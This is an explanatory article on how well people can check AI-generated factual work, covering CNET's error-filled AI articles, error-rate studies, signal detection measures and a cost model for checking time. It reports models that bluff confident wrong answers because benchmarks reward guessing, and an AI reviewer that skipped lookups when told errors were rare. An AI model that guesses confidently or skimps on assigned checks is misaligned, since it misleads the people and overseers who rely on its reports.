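# Human checking of AI-generated information: how far people can supervise a tool that is right about half the time

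## What a person who checks AI output is asked to do

Organisations that use generative AI for factual work usually have a person, here called a checker, review the output before anyone relies on it. The checker might be an editor, a lawyer, a radiologist or a compliance officer. Engineers and regulators call this arrangement a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that many fields now treat it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that it fails easily. Overseers miss wrong outputs, and a badly designed arrangement can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

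### CNET's machine-written articles

An early, well-documented failure occurred at CNET, an American technology news site. From November 2022, its personal finance team used an in-house AI tool to help write 77 short explainers, with headlines like "How to Close A Bank Account". CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* reports editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo's account that editors wrote the outlines, then added to and edited the AI drafts before publishing. When the practice came to light in January 2023, Guglielmo said that an editor "with topical expertise" had reviewed and fact-checked every story.

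Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) then went through one of the articles she had held up as an example, a basic guide to compound interest. The guide said that a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3% will "earn" $10,300 in the first year, when the saver would earn $300. It also said that a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4% would pay a flat $1,000 of interest every year, but the interest shrinks as the borrower pays off the balance. Finally, it said that one-year certificates of deposit compound only once, but Chase and Capital One were selling certificates at the time that compounded more than once.

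CNET audited the rest only after this outside complaint. It issued corrections on 41 of the 77 stories, according to The Verge's *CNET Found Errors in More Than Half Of Its AI-Written Stories* (2023). That figure reflects errors that remained after editing, so it isn't the tool's error rate, though people often quote it as one. It also includes a handful of corrections for copied phrases and others for small things such as incomplete company names. Nobody published how many mistakes the drafts originally contained, so the share the editors caught is unknown.

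The count is also per story, which makes the tool look worse than a count per claim would. If each story contained thirty separate claims and mistakes fell at random, an error rate of 2.5% per claim would put at least one mistake in 53% of the stories, which is CNET's proportion.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed inattention for the errors the editors missed. He thought they trusted the prose because it looked good enough. Futurism also suspected that they had stopped paying close attention. Both were guessing, since neither had watched the editors work. Too little time or too little knowledge of finance would have led to the same corrections. Developers have long since replaced the tool's generation of models, but newer models still make the same kind of mistake, a false statement in good English.

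### Why the mistakes read so well

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) work out which mistakes this stage should leave behind, starting from the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used for this sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. They prove that the model's error rate in writing must be at least about twice its error rate in sorting. The model will therefore make errors when it writes about things that are hard to sort.

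Training makes a model's sentences fluent but leaves gaps in its facts, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in every document, while a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no false statements.

Later stages of training reduce these errors, and the bound no longer applies after them. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer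 errors because it often declined to answer.

The guesses also don't look like guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the answers of a student bluffing in a written exam, who writes "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

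Editors of human writers learn to look harder at clumsy or vague passages, because a writer who is rushed or out of their depth tends to produce them. There is some evidence that signals like this used to work and that language models have made them unreliable. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines written applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models, a carefully tailored application was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Employers valued tailoring, and a standard deviation more of it raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish.

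In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review). More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI help, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. These are correlations, and the method for detecting AI help uses only abstracts and misses authors who rewrite heavily.

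Neither study measured factual errors, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did, in a test of legal answers from a range of models. It reports almost no correlation (0.08) between how relevant an answer sounded and whether it was correct. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators recognised errors less well as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Marcus suggested that CNET's editors might have been warier of articles full of spelling mistakes, which seems likely. Without such hints, a checker has to redo the sum or open the source, which takes longer.

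### Three jobs with one name

How much of that slow work a checker does depends on the job, and "human in the loop" covers several jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for further training. For factual work, it is more useful to look at the person's daily tasks.

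Some checkers read a finished draft from top to bottom and decide whether it can go out. This is quick, but it depends mostly on whether anything seems off, and fluent writing makes that impression less reliable. When software repeatedly prompts people for approval, they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

Other checkers verify the text by breaking it into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, and comparing each with outside evidence. An editor who verified the compound interest guide would have had to calculate the car loan's interest year by year, which takes far longer than reading the sentence about it. The time needed grows with the number of claims, however well the text is written.

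The third job is to watch a stream of outputs, nearly all of them fine, and notice the one that isn't. A compliance officer does this when reviewing transactions that a model has already sorted and approving most of them. The difficulty is staying alert when little happens, a problem psychologists have studied since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s.

The jobs go wrong in different ways. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* contrasts the burden of verification, where people have too much to examine, with "vigilance atrophy", where they have too little to do. Hallsworth thinks the two need almost opposite remedies, and that one person can suffer from both on the same day. An organisation that promises verification but gives its staff only enough time to approve has a third problem, which more alertness won't solve.

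The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's privacy watchdog, adopts the sensible standard that human oversight is effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Finding out whether it does requires counting those outcomes.

### Counting catches and false alarms

The usual tool for the counting is signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with telling signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people overseeing AI. The "signal" in this case is an error. Take a text of 100 claims, 50 of them wrong, and a checker who marks each claim as wrong or lets it pass:

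| | Claim is wrong (50) | Claim is correct (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker marks it as wrong | 40 catches | 10 false alarms |
| Checker lets it pass | 10 misses (escaped errors) | 40 correct passes |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Neither rate means much without the other, because someone who marked every claim as wrong would catch every error but also reject every correct claim.

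The theory supposes that each claim gives the checker some amount of evidence that something is amiss. Wrong claims give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the checker decides to mark a claim. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formulas, in which z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve:

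d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the checker above, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.7 and the criterion is 0, meaning no bias toward flagging or accepting answers. When a test contains few errors, a rate is often exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. The standard fix adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so four errors caught out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

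The reason for computing two numbers shows up when several checkers work on the same 100 claims:

| Checker | Catches (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 40 | 10 | 80 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 45 | 17 | 78 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Trusting | 33 | 5 | 78 | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Reads only half the claims | 20 | 5 | 65 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

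The suspicious checker and the trusting one make the same number of right decisions and are equally good at telling wrong claims from correct ones (they have the same d′), but the suspicious one lets 5 errors through and the trusting one lets through 17. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI assistance often overlook shifts in how much evidence people demand (their criterion), because they report accuracy or how often people agree with the machine. Instructions or incentives may change a person's criterion, but raising d′ takes better evidence, more time or more knowledge.

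### Automation bias and complacency

Explanations of why checkers let errors through often use two terms, automation bias and complacency, which Mitchell and colleagues list separately. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is becoming less watchful over a machine that has seemed reliable. An editor who reads that the saver will earn $10,300, and accepts the figure because the software produced it, shows automation bias. This can happen with the very first article the editor checks. Complacency takes longer to develop because, as Hallsworth says, people come to trust a reliable machine and that trust makes them complacent.

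Marcus retells an example of complacency from Google's early work on self-driving cars. In 2013 the company lent test cars to about 100 employees, gave them two hours of training and told them to pay attention because the cars could still fail. While his car was travelling at 65 miles per hour on the freeway, one man noticed that his phone battery was low, turned round to get a laptop and cable out of his bag, and plugged the phone in.

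In the table, mild automation bias might look like the trusting checker, who examines every claim but leans toward accepting it. Complacency looks more like the last row, where the checker passes half the claims unread and d′ itself drops. The two are harder to separate in real cases, because someone who trusts the machine soon stops checking its output. When the only evidence is the errors that got through, as at CNET, nobody can tell whether the bias or the complacency came first.

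### The same checker at a different error rate

All of these figures are for a tool that is wrong half the time. If the even-handed checker reviews 1,000 claims from such a tool, 500 will be wrong. The checker catches 400 of them and raises 100 false alarms, and 20% of the claims that pass are still wrong. If the tool is wrong only one time in a hundred, the same checker catches 8 of the 10 errors in 1,000 claims and raises 198 false alarms, so only about one in 26 of the marked claims is wrong. Of the claims that pass, 0.25% are wrong, compared with 1% before checking.

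Should the checker become more trusting, then? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best threshold. The checker should mark a claim when the evidence is β times likelier to come from a wrong claim than from a correct one, where

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of an escaped error)

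If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 1 for the tool that is wrong half the time and 99 for the tool that is wrong once in a hundred. With a d′ of 1.7 and a β of 99, a checker would catch about 3% of the errors, and would be right to let the rest through, because the extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit of catching them. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β returns to 1 and the 198 false alarms are worth accepting. In most factual work a false alarm takes some minutes to resolve and a missed error can do a good deal more harm. How much more is for the organisation to decide, and if it doesn't, each checker will decide individually.

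The calculations also assume that a checker's sensitivity and criterion stay the same at every error rate and from the first hour to the sixth month, but people vary in both. An organisation needs to know how much of the error a person can remove at a given error rate, at what cost, and for how long.

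## Measuring how often the tool is wrong

Published error rates for AI tools are hard to plan with because they vary so widely. Since autumn 2025, researchers have put the share of bad answers anywhere from 4% to 90%. Most of these figures are sound within their scope, but they measure different things, so an organisation that relies on a headline figure may staff its checking for the wrong task.

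### Where "half" comes from

The idea that chatbots are right about half the time comes mainly from two studies of the chatbots of early 2025. The larger is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and nobody picked them for difficulty. Journalists who didn't know which assistant had written which answer then rated 2,709 answers. (The EBU's total of more than 3,000 includes extra local questions, which the main results leave out.)

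They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, including misquotation. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of the answers, the assistant cited a page that didn't support what it had written, or cited nothing.

On factual accuracy alone, the journalists in the same study rated 1,364 of the 2,709 answers (50%) completely accurate. Another 31% had minor inaccuracies that wouldn't materially mislead a reader, and 17% had significant ones. The journalists couldn't judge the rest. So these assistants were right about half the time if "right" means an answer with no factual errors, but that doesn't mean half of what they wrote was false.

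The other study, on health, was run in February 2025. Researchers asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, with 30% rated "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly" problematic.

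BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional advice. The experts also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, so an answer could do badly without containing a false sentence. The researchers wrote their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they accept that this may have inflated the share of problematic answers. *BMJ Open* published the study in April 2026, 14 months after the chatbots answered.

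Both studies found rates near 50%, but this is a coincidence. One used ordinary questions and counted answers with any factual error, while the other used questions meant to cause trouble and counted potentially harmful answers.

### What counts as an error

The definition of an error can change which tool looks best. In the EBU study, Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems. On factual accuracy alone, it had slightly fewer significant issues than the others, with 94 in 675 answers. A newsroom that publishes an assistant's links would have had good reason to avoid Gemini, while a team that looks up every fact itself might have preferred it.

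Forum AI's test of four chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions found an even wider gap between the rate of factual errors and the overall failure rate. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, while 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". The 36% is the better starting point for estimating how many false statements an organisation's checkers will meet, but the 90% matters more if they also have to judge balance and sources.

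### Which questions, and whether the tool can search

The choice of questions matters about as much. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup matches and in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", although both sets of answers came from the same assistants in the same few weeks.

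Differences like this make it hard to tell how much newer models have improved. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a small test of newer chatbots on a type of wrist injury, reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers (18%). All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. That rate is much lower than the 50% in *BMJ Open*, but the two studies also used different questions and definitions of an error.

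The most favourable recent figures come from an audit of how accurately chatbots answer questions about same-day news. The best chatbots got more than nine in ten right, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, published by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, in June 2026. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe how they ran the audit. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories in six languages and put each one to six chatbots with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%.

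Each question came with five possible answers. On a single day's questions in April, the team also tested the systems without these options. Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, so the error rate more than doubled. The stronger systems lost only 11 to 13 points, which would still leave the best of them wrong about one time in six. People at work rarely give a chatbot five options, so the lower figures are a better guide to accuracy at work.

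Search made an even bigger difference. Without it, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions dropped to between 51% and 61%. The chatbots' training had ended before the events, so they had to infer the answer from the options and what they already knew. Even with search on, more than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found nothing useful or relied on a page about something slightly different.

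One chatbot, for example, was asked for India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that put it at 10–12%, and it answered 10%. A checker who opened that site would have found support for the wrong answer.

The audit's high scores also depended on well-formed questions. When Suzgun and colleagues added a small false detail to questions about American and Canadian news, the accuracy of the four leading chatbots they tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other five languages (89–91%). An organisation whose staff write prompts from half-remembered names and dates should expect lower accuracy than the headline figures.

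### What a "hallucination rate" measures

One published figure for the models of autumn 2026 sounds far worse. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%. This rate is not the share of answers that are wrong. If it were, one of the strongest models available would be less accurate than the free chatbots of 2025.

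The figure comes from a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version: 6,000 short factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software, which models must answer from memory, without search. The team tried out the questions on leading models to make sure that the set was hard. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. The company then calculates

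hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

This formula gives the share of guesses among only the questions that the model couldn't answer correctly, so a model that answers nearly every question correctly can still have a high rate.

The company's other results let readers calculate how often a model is wrong overall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of all questions wrong. It declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%, nearly as high as Astra's.

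The same arithmetic works for two models from the original paper. The last column gives the share of wrong answers once declined and partly correct ones are set aside:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
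| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, yet more than half of its answers were wrong. Fable's hallucination rate is twice as high, but only about one in eight of its answers was wrong. A checker reviews the answers a tool gives, so the last column is closest to the error rate a checker would see.

The hallucination rate is still useful because it shows how a model responds when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, so in such cases it nearly always declines or gives a partial answer instead of a wrong one. This greatly helps checkers, who can see a refusal at once but may take a long time to find a confident guess.

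The table also shows how quickly "half" has become outdated for the best models. The top score has risen from 39% correct in November 2025 to 79% now, even though the company has since removed some of the easier questions. Most office work involves easier questions than these and a tool that can search, so the 13% figure doesn't predict results in anyone's own work either.

### From single claims to whole texts

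Nearly all of these figures are per answer, but an answer usually contains several claims. If each claim is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, a text of n claims is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. For example, if a tool gets 93% of its claims right, a text of ten claims has a 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, chance of containing no mistakes.

| Chance that each claim is right | 10 claims | 30 claims | 50 claims |
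|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 11% | 3% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The EBU journalists found that half the answers were completely accurate. They didn't count the claims in each answer, but if a typical answer contained ten, that result would fit a tool that gets about 93% of its claims right.

Real mistakes aren't independent, because a tool that relies on the wrong page will probably get several facts wrong together. Suppose a text makes ten claims, five from each of two pages, and each page has a 93% chance of being the right one. If claims from the right page are always correct and claims from the wrong page are always wrong, the whole text is correct 0.93², or 86%, of the time. The error rate per claim is still 7%, but the errors are concentrated in fewer texts than if they were independent.

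How often a checker is right to mark something as wrong depends on whether the checker judges whole answers or single claims. If half of a tool's answers are wrong, four out of five of the answers that the even-handed checker from the earlier example marks as wrong will really be wrong. If 7% of the same tool's claims are wrong, fewer than one in four of the claims that this checker marks will be.

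Some researchers measure error by counting fabricated references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it had fewer references that could be wrong.

### Measuring it on one's own work

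An organisation has to measure its own tool's error rate to know it. Before anyone looks at the output, the people in charge should write down the unit they will count and what makes it wrong. The best unit is whatever the checker will accept or reject, whether that is a claim, an answer or a document.

They then list everything the tool produced for the task over some recent period and use a random number generator to choose, say, 100 items. Random selection avoids relying on items that people complained about, which would overstate the error rate, or on a vendor's examples, which would understate it. The sample has to come from the raw output, not from edited text like CNET's published stories. If the work includes several kinds of question, each kind needs its own sample, since one average could hide a gap as wide as the one between the World Cup and the trade war. The sample should exclude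 errors planted to test the checkers.

Someone who knows the subject then checks each item against sources, without knowing which tool wrote it or what an earlier checker decided. They should open the sources the tool cites and also look for their own, because of cases like the merchant mariners. They should judge each item by the facts at the time the tool answered, as the EBU's journalists did.

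It helps to have a second person repeat part of the checking, including some of the items that passed. The EBU's project teams reviewed every issue that a journalist had rated significant, to make sure the evidence was clear. Reviewing only those issues can remove false alarms but can't find errors the first person missed, so it can only lower the estimate.

Each error also needs a severity grade. The EBU grades errors by whether they could materially mislead a reader, which is a reasonable test to copy. Without grades, an incomplete company name counts as much as a wrong interest payment, and the EBU's figures could support an error rate of either 17% or 48%.

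The result is an estimate, and a sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for chance. If p is the share of items that were right and n is the number of items, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a tool gets 52 out of 100 items right, its estimated accuracy is 52% plus or minus 10 points, or roughly 42% to 62%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many items. If another tool gets 62 out of 100, the difference between the two could easily be luck.

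For a tool that is rarely wrong, this formula breaks down. One error in 100 items would give an error rate between −1% and 3%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, handles such cases better:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), where z = 1.96

With p now standing for the share of wrong items, one error in 100 gives an interval from about 0.2% to 5.4%. The top of that range is nearly thirty times the bottom, so the organisation would know little about how many errors to expect. Finding no errors doesn't settle the matter either. ChatGPT 5.5's perfect record on 11 questions about wrist injuries is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. (How many clean samples would justify an end to checking depends on what a missed error costs.)

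Both formulas assume that the items are independent, but claims from the same text usually aren't. A standard correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims taken from each text and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten claims from each of ten texts and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 claims give only about as much information as 36 independent ones. It is better to take one or two claims from each of many texts. The same caution applies to the EBU study, which has 2,709 answers but only 30 main questions, so its results are more precise for those questions than for news in general.

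Any such estimate holds for one model and one task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59%, though Artificial Analysis had changed its questions in between. An upgrade can also make a tool worse at the task an organisation needs it for. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software code, where it more often left out key facts.

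An organisation should therefore draw a new sample whenever the model or the task changes. It may not notice a change of model, so drawing a new sample every few months is a safeguard, even when nothing seems to have changed. Between the EBU's test in the early summer of 2025 and the publication of its results in October, OpenAI replaced the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, while the free versions of Copilot and Perplexity gave users no choice of model.

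## Deciding what to give the tool and whether checking pays

An organisation that has measured its tool's error rate can work out which parts of a job to give the tool, and whether the tool still saves time once a person has checked its work. Sometimes it doesn't, because checking can take nearly as long as doing the job by hand, and fixing one serious mistake that the checker missed can use up the time saved on dozens of other drafts.

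### Who drafts and who checks

At CNET, the tool wrote the drafts and a person checked everything. This works best when a text is slow to write but quick to check, such as a routine summary of figures that the editor already has. The drawback is that every mistake the tool makes stays in the text unless the checker finds it.

An organisation can also have a person write the text and use the tool to look for mistakes. This saves no writing time, but the tool's errors do less harm. A false warning wastes a few minutes of the writer's time, and a missed mistake leaves the text no worse than it would have been without the tool. Even a tool whose warnings are wrong half the time can be useful. If it raises ten warnings and each takes three minutes to check, the writer finds five mistakes in half an hour. The main danger is that a writer accepts a warning without checking it and replaces a correct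 figure with a wrong one.

A more cautious approach is to use the tool only to find leads and sources. The person reads what it finds and writes the text from that, without copying in the tool's own statements. If opening a source takes two minutes and half the sources are useless, finding each useful one takes four minutes on average. But a person can judge only the sources the tool found, not the ones it missed. Some sources also look right but aren't, like the industry site with the wrong figure for India's merchant mariners.

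Finally, the tool can process everything while a person reviews only the riskiest items. This can save the most human time, provided that something reliably separates the risky items from the safe ones. (Collecting a human answer and an AI answer separately and choosing between them is also possible, but it saves no human time.)

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI alone, but it did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The models are old now, but the result is still a reason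 not to assign checking to whoever happens to be free.

One explanation is that people often can't tell when the AI is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation of an AI's answer helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the answer, which most explanations don't. When a chatbot calculates the interest on a car loan, giving reasons makes its figure more persuasive, while showing the loan balance month by month lets an editor recalculate any row. By this argument, a less accurate tool can be more useful than a more accurate one if its mistakes are easier to find.

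### How long checking should take

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, quantifies this using search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Lijo is an independent researcher with no data on human checkers, but the main results take only a few lines of algebra to derive.

Suppose that a share q of the tool's drafts contain an error. If a draft contains one, a checker who spends V minutes on it finds the error with probability

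1 − exp(−V ÷ κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. If κ is 5, the checker finds 63% of the errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 98% in twenty. Repairing an error takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, often for someone else. The average cost of a draft, in minutes, is then

V + q × R × (1 − exp(−V ÷ κ)) + q × c × exp(−V ÷ κ)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute of repairs and later trouble. It saves q × (c − R) ÷ κ × exp(−V ÷ κ) minutes, which shrinks as V grows. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best time to stop:

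V = κ × ln(q × (c − R) ÷ κ)

If q is below κ ÷ (c − R), even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the best V is zero.

Suppose that a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 590, so checking pays only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. For a checker who stops at the best time, the average minutes per draft are:

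| Drafts with an error | Checking | Repairs | Time on the clock | Later cost of escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 | 4.9 | 25.3 | 5.1 | 30.4 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 14.4 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the same job takes 30 minutes by hand, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time cuts that in half. A tool that is wrong half the time gains the organisation nothing, because undetected errors take up slightly more time than the nearly five minutes it saves on the job.

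If we leave out the time it takes to write a prompt and wait for the draft, as these figures do, the tool saves time when fewer than 48% of its drafts are wrong. If prompting and waiting take two minutes, that limit falls to 39%. The figures also assume that people working by hand make no mistakes. If one handmade draft in a hundred contained an error that took just as long to put right, the job would take 36 minutes by hand on average, and even the tool that is wrong half the time would be worth using.

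The later cost is the same in the first three rows because the same share of drafts, 0.85%, goes out with an error. The checker stops when an error is too unlikely to justify another minute of checking, and that threshold doesn't depend on how likely an error was at the start. So improving a tool that still needs checking makes the work faster but doesn't make the finished text more accurate.

Making errors easier to find saves time and lets fewer errors through. For the tool that is wrong half the time, halving the error rate cuts the total time from 30.4 to 24.4 minutes. Halving κ instead, perhaps by having the tool quote the exact passage behind each figure, cuts it to 19.4 minutes and halves the share of drafts that go out with an error. Accuracy alone would save as much time only if the error rate fell from 50% to 12%.

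### The cost of trusting the tool too much

These calculations assume the checker knows the error rate. Suppose the tool is wrong half the time, but the checker has seen a benchmark result for easier questions and thinks it is wrong only 5% of the time. The checker spends 9 minutes on each draft instead of 20 and finishes about 12 minutes sooner. But 8.5% of the drafts now go out with an error, and the total, including the loss from errors, rises from 30 to 64 minutes. A manager who measured only the time spent would think this checker was more productive.

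In general, if the true error rate is m times what the checker believes, and the checker still does some checking, the mistake costs

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft. Believing that the tool is ten times better than it is costs 33 minutes, while believing that it is ten times worse costs only 7. When nobody has measured the error rate, it is cheaper to guess too high than too low.

Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the result may not carry over to people. The reviewer checked briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave this rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time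 estimates in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later trouble.

In a related test, the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines in 96% of the reviews, although the formula recommends adjusting effort gradually.

### When checking can stop

An organisation can stop checking once it has evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. If an audit of k drafts finds no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3 ÷ k. It therefore needs about 3 ÷ threshold error-free drafts. In the example, the exact formula gives 352.

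Checking 352 drafts at 20 minutes each would take the auditors 117 hours, and they must be thorough enough to find any error. If they find one, they need to check about 560 drafts in total. A tool that is good enough may also fail the test by bad luck. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 drafts in a row without an error.

The number depends heavily on what an escaped error costs. With κ at 5 minutes and repairs at 10 minutes as before:

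| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold | Clean drafts needed | Total per draft, 50% wrong | Total per draft, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | 3,588 | 42 minutes | 26 minutes |

A tool that is wrong 5% of the time needs no checking if it writes internal notes whose mistakes take an hour to sort out. If it drafts court filings and a mistake takes 100 hours to sort out, it needs 20 minutes of checking per draft, and few organisations will ever collect enough error-free drafts to stop checking. Even if each error took ten hours, a team that produces ten drafts a week would need 35 weeks to collect enough, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

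### Checking only some of the items

An organisation that can't stop checking altogether may still be able to skip some items. The same threshold applies to any group it skips, so it needs a signal, such as the tool's stated confidence, that separates right answers from wrong ones.

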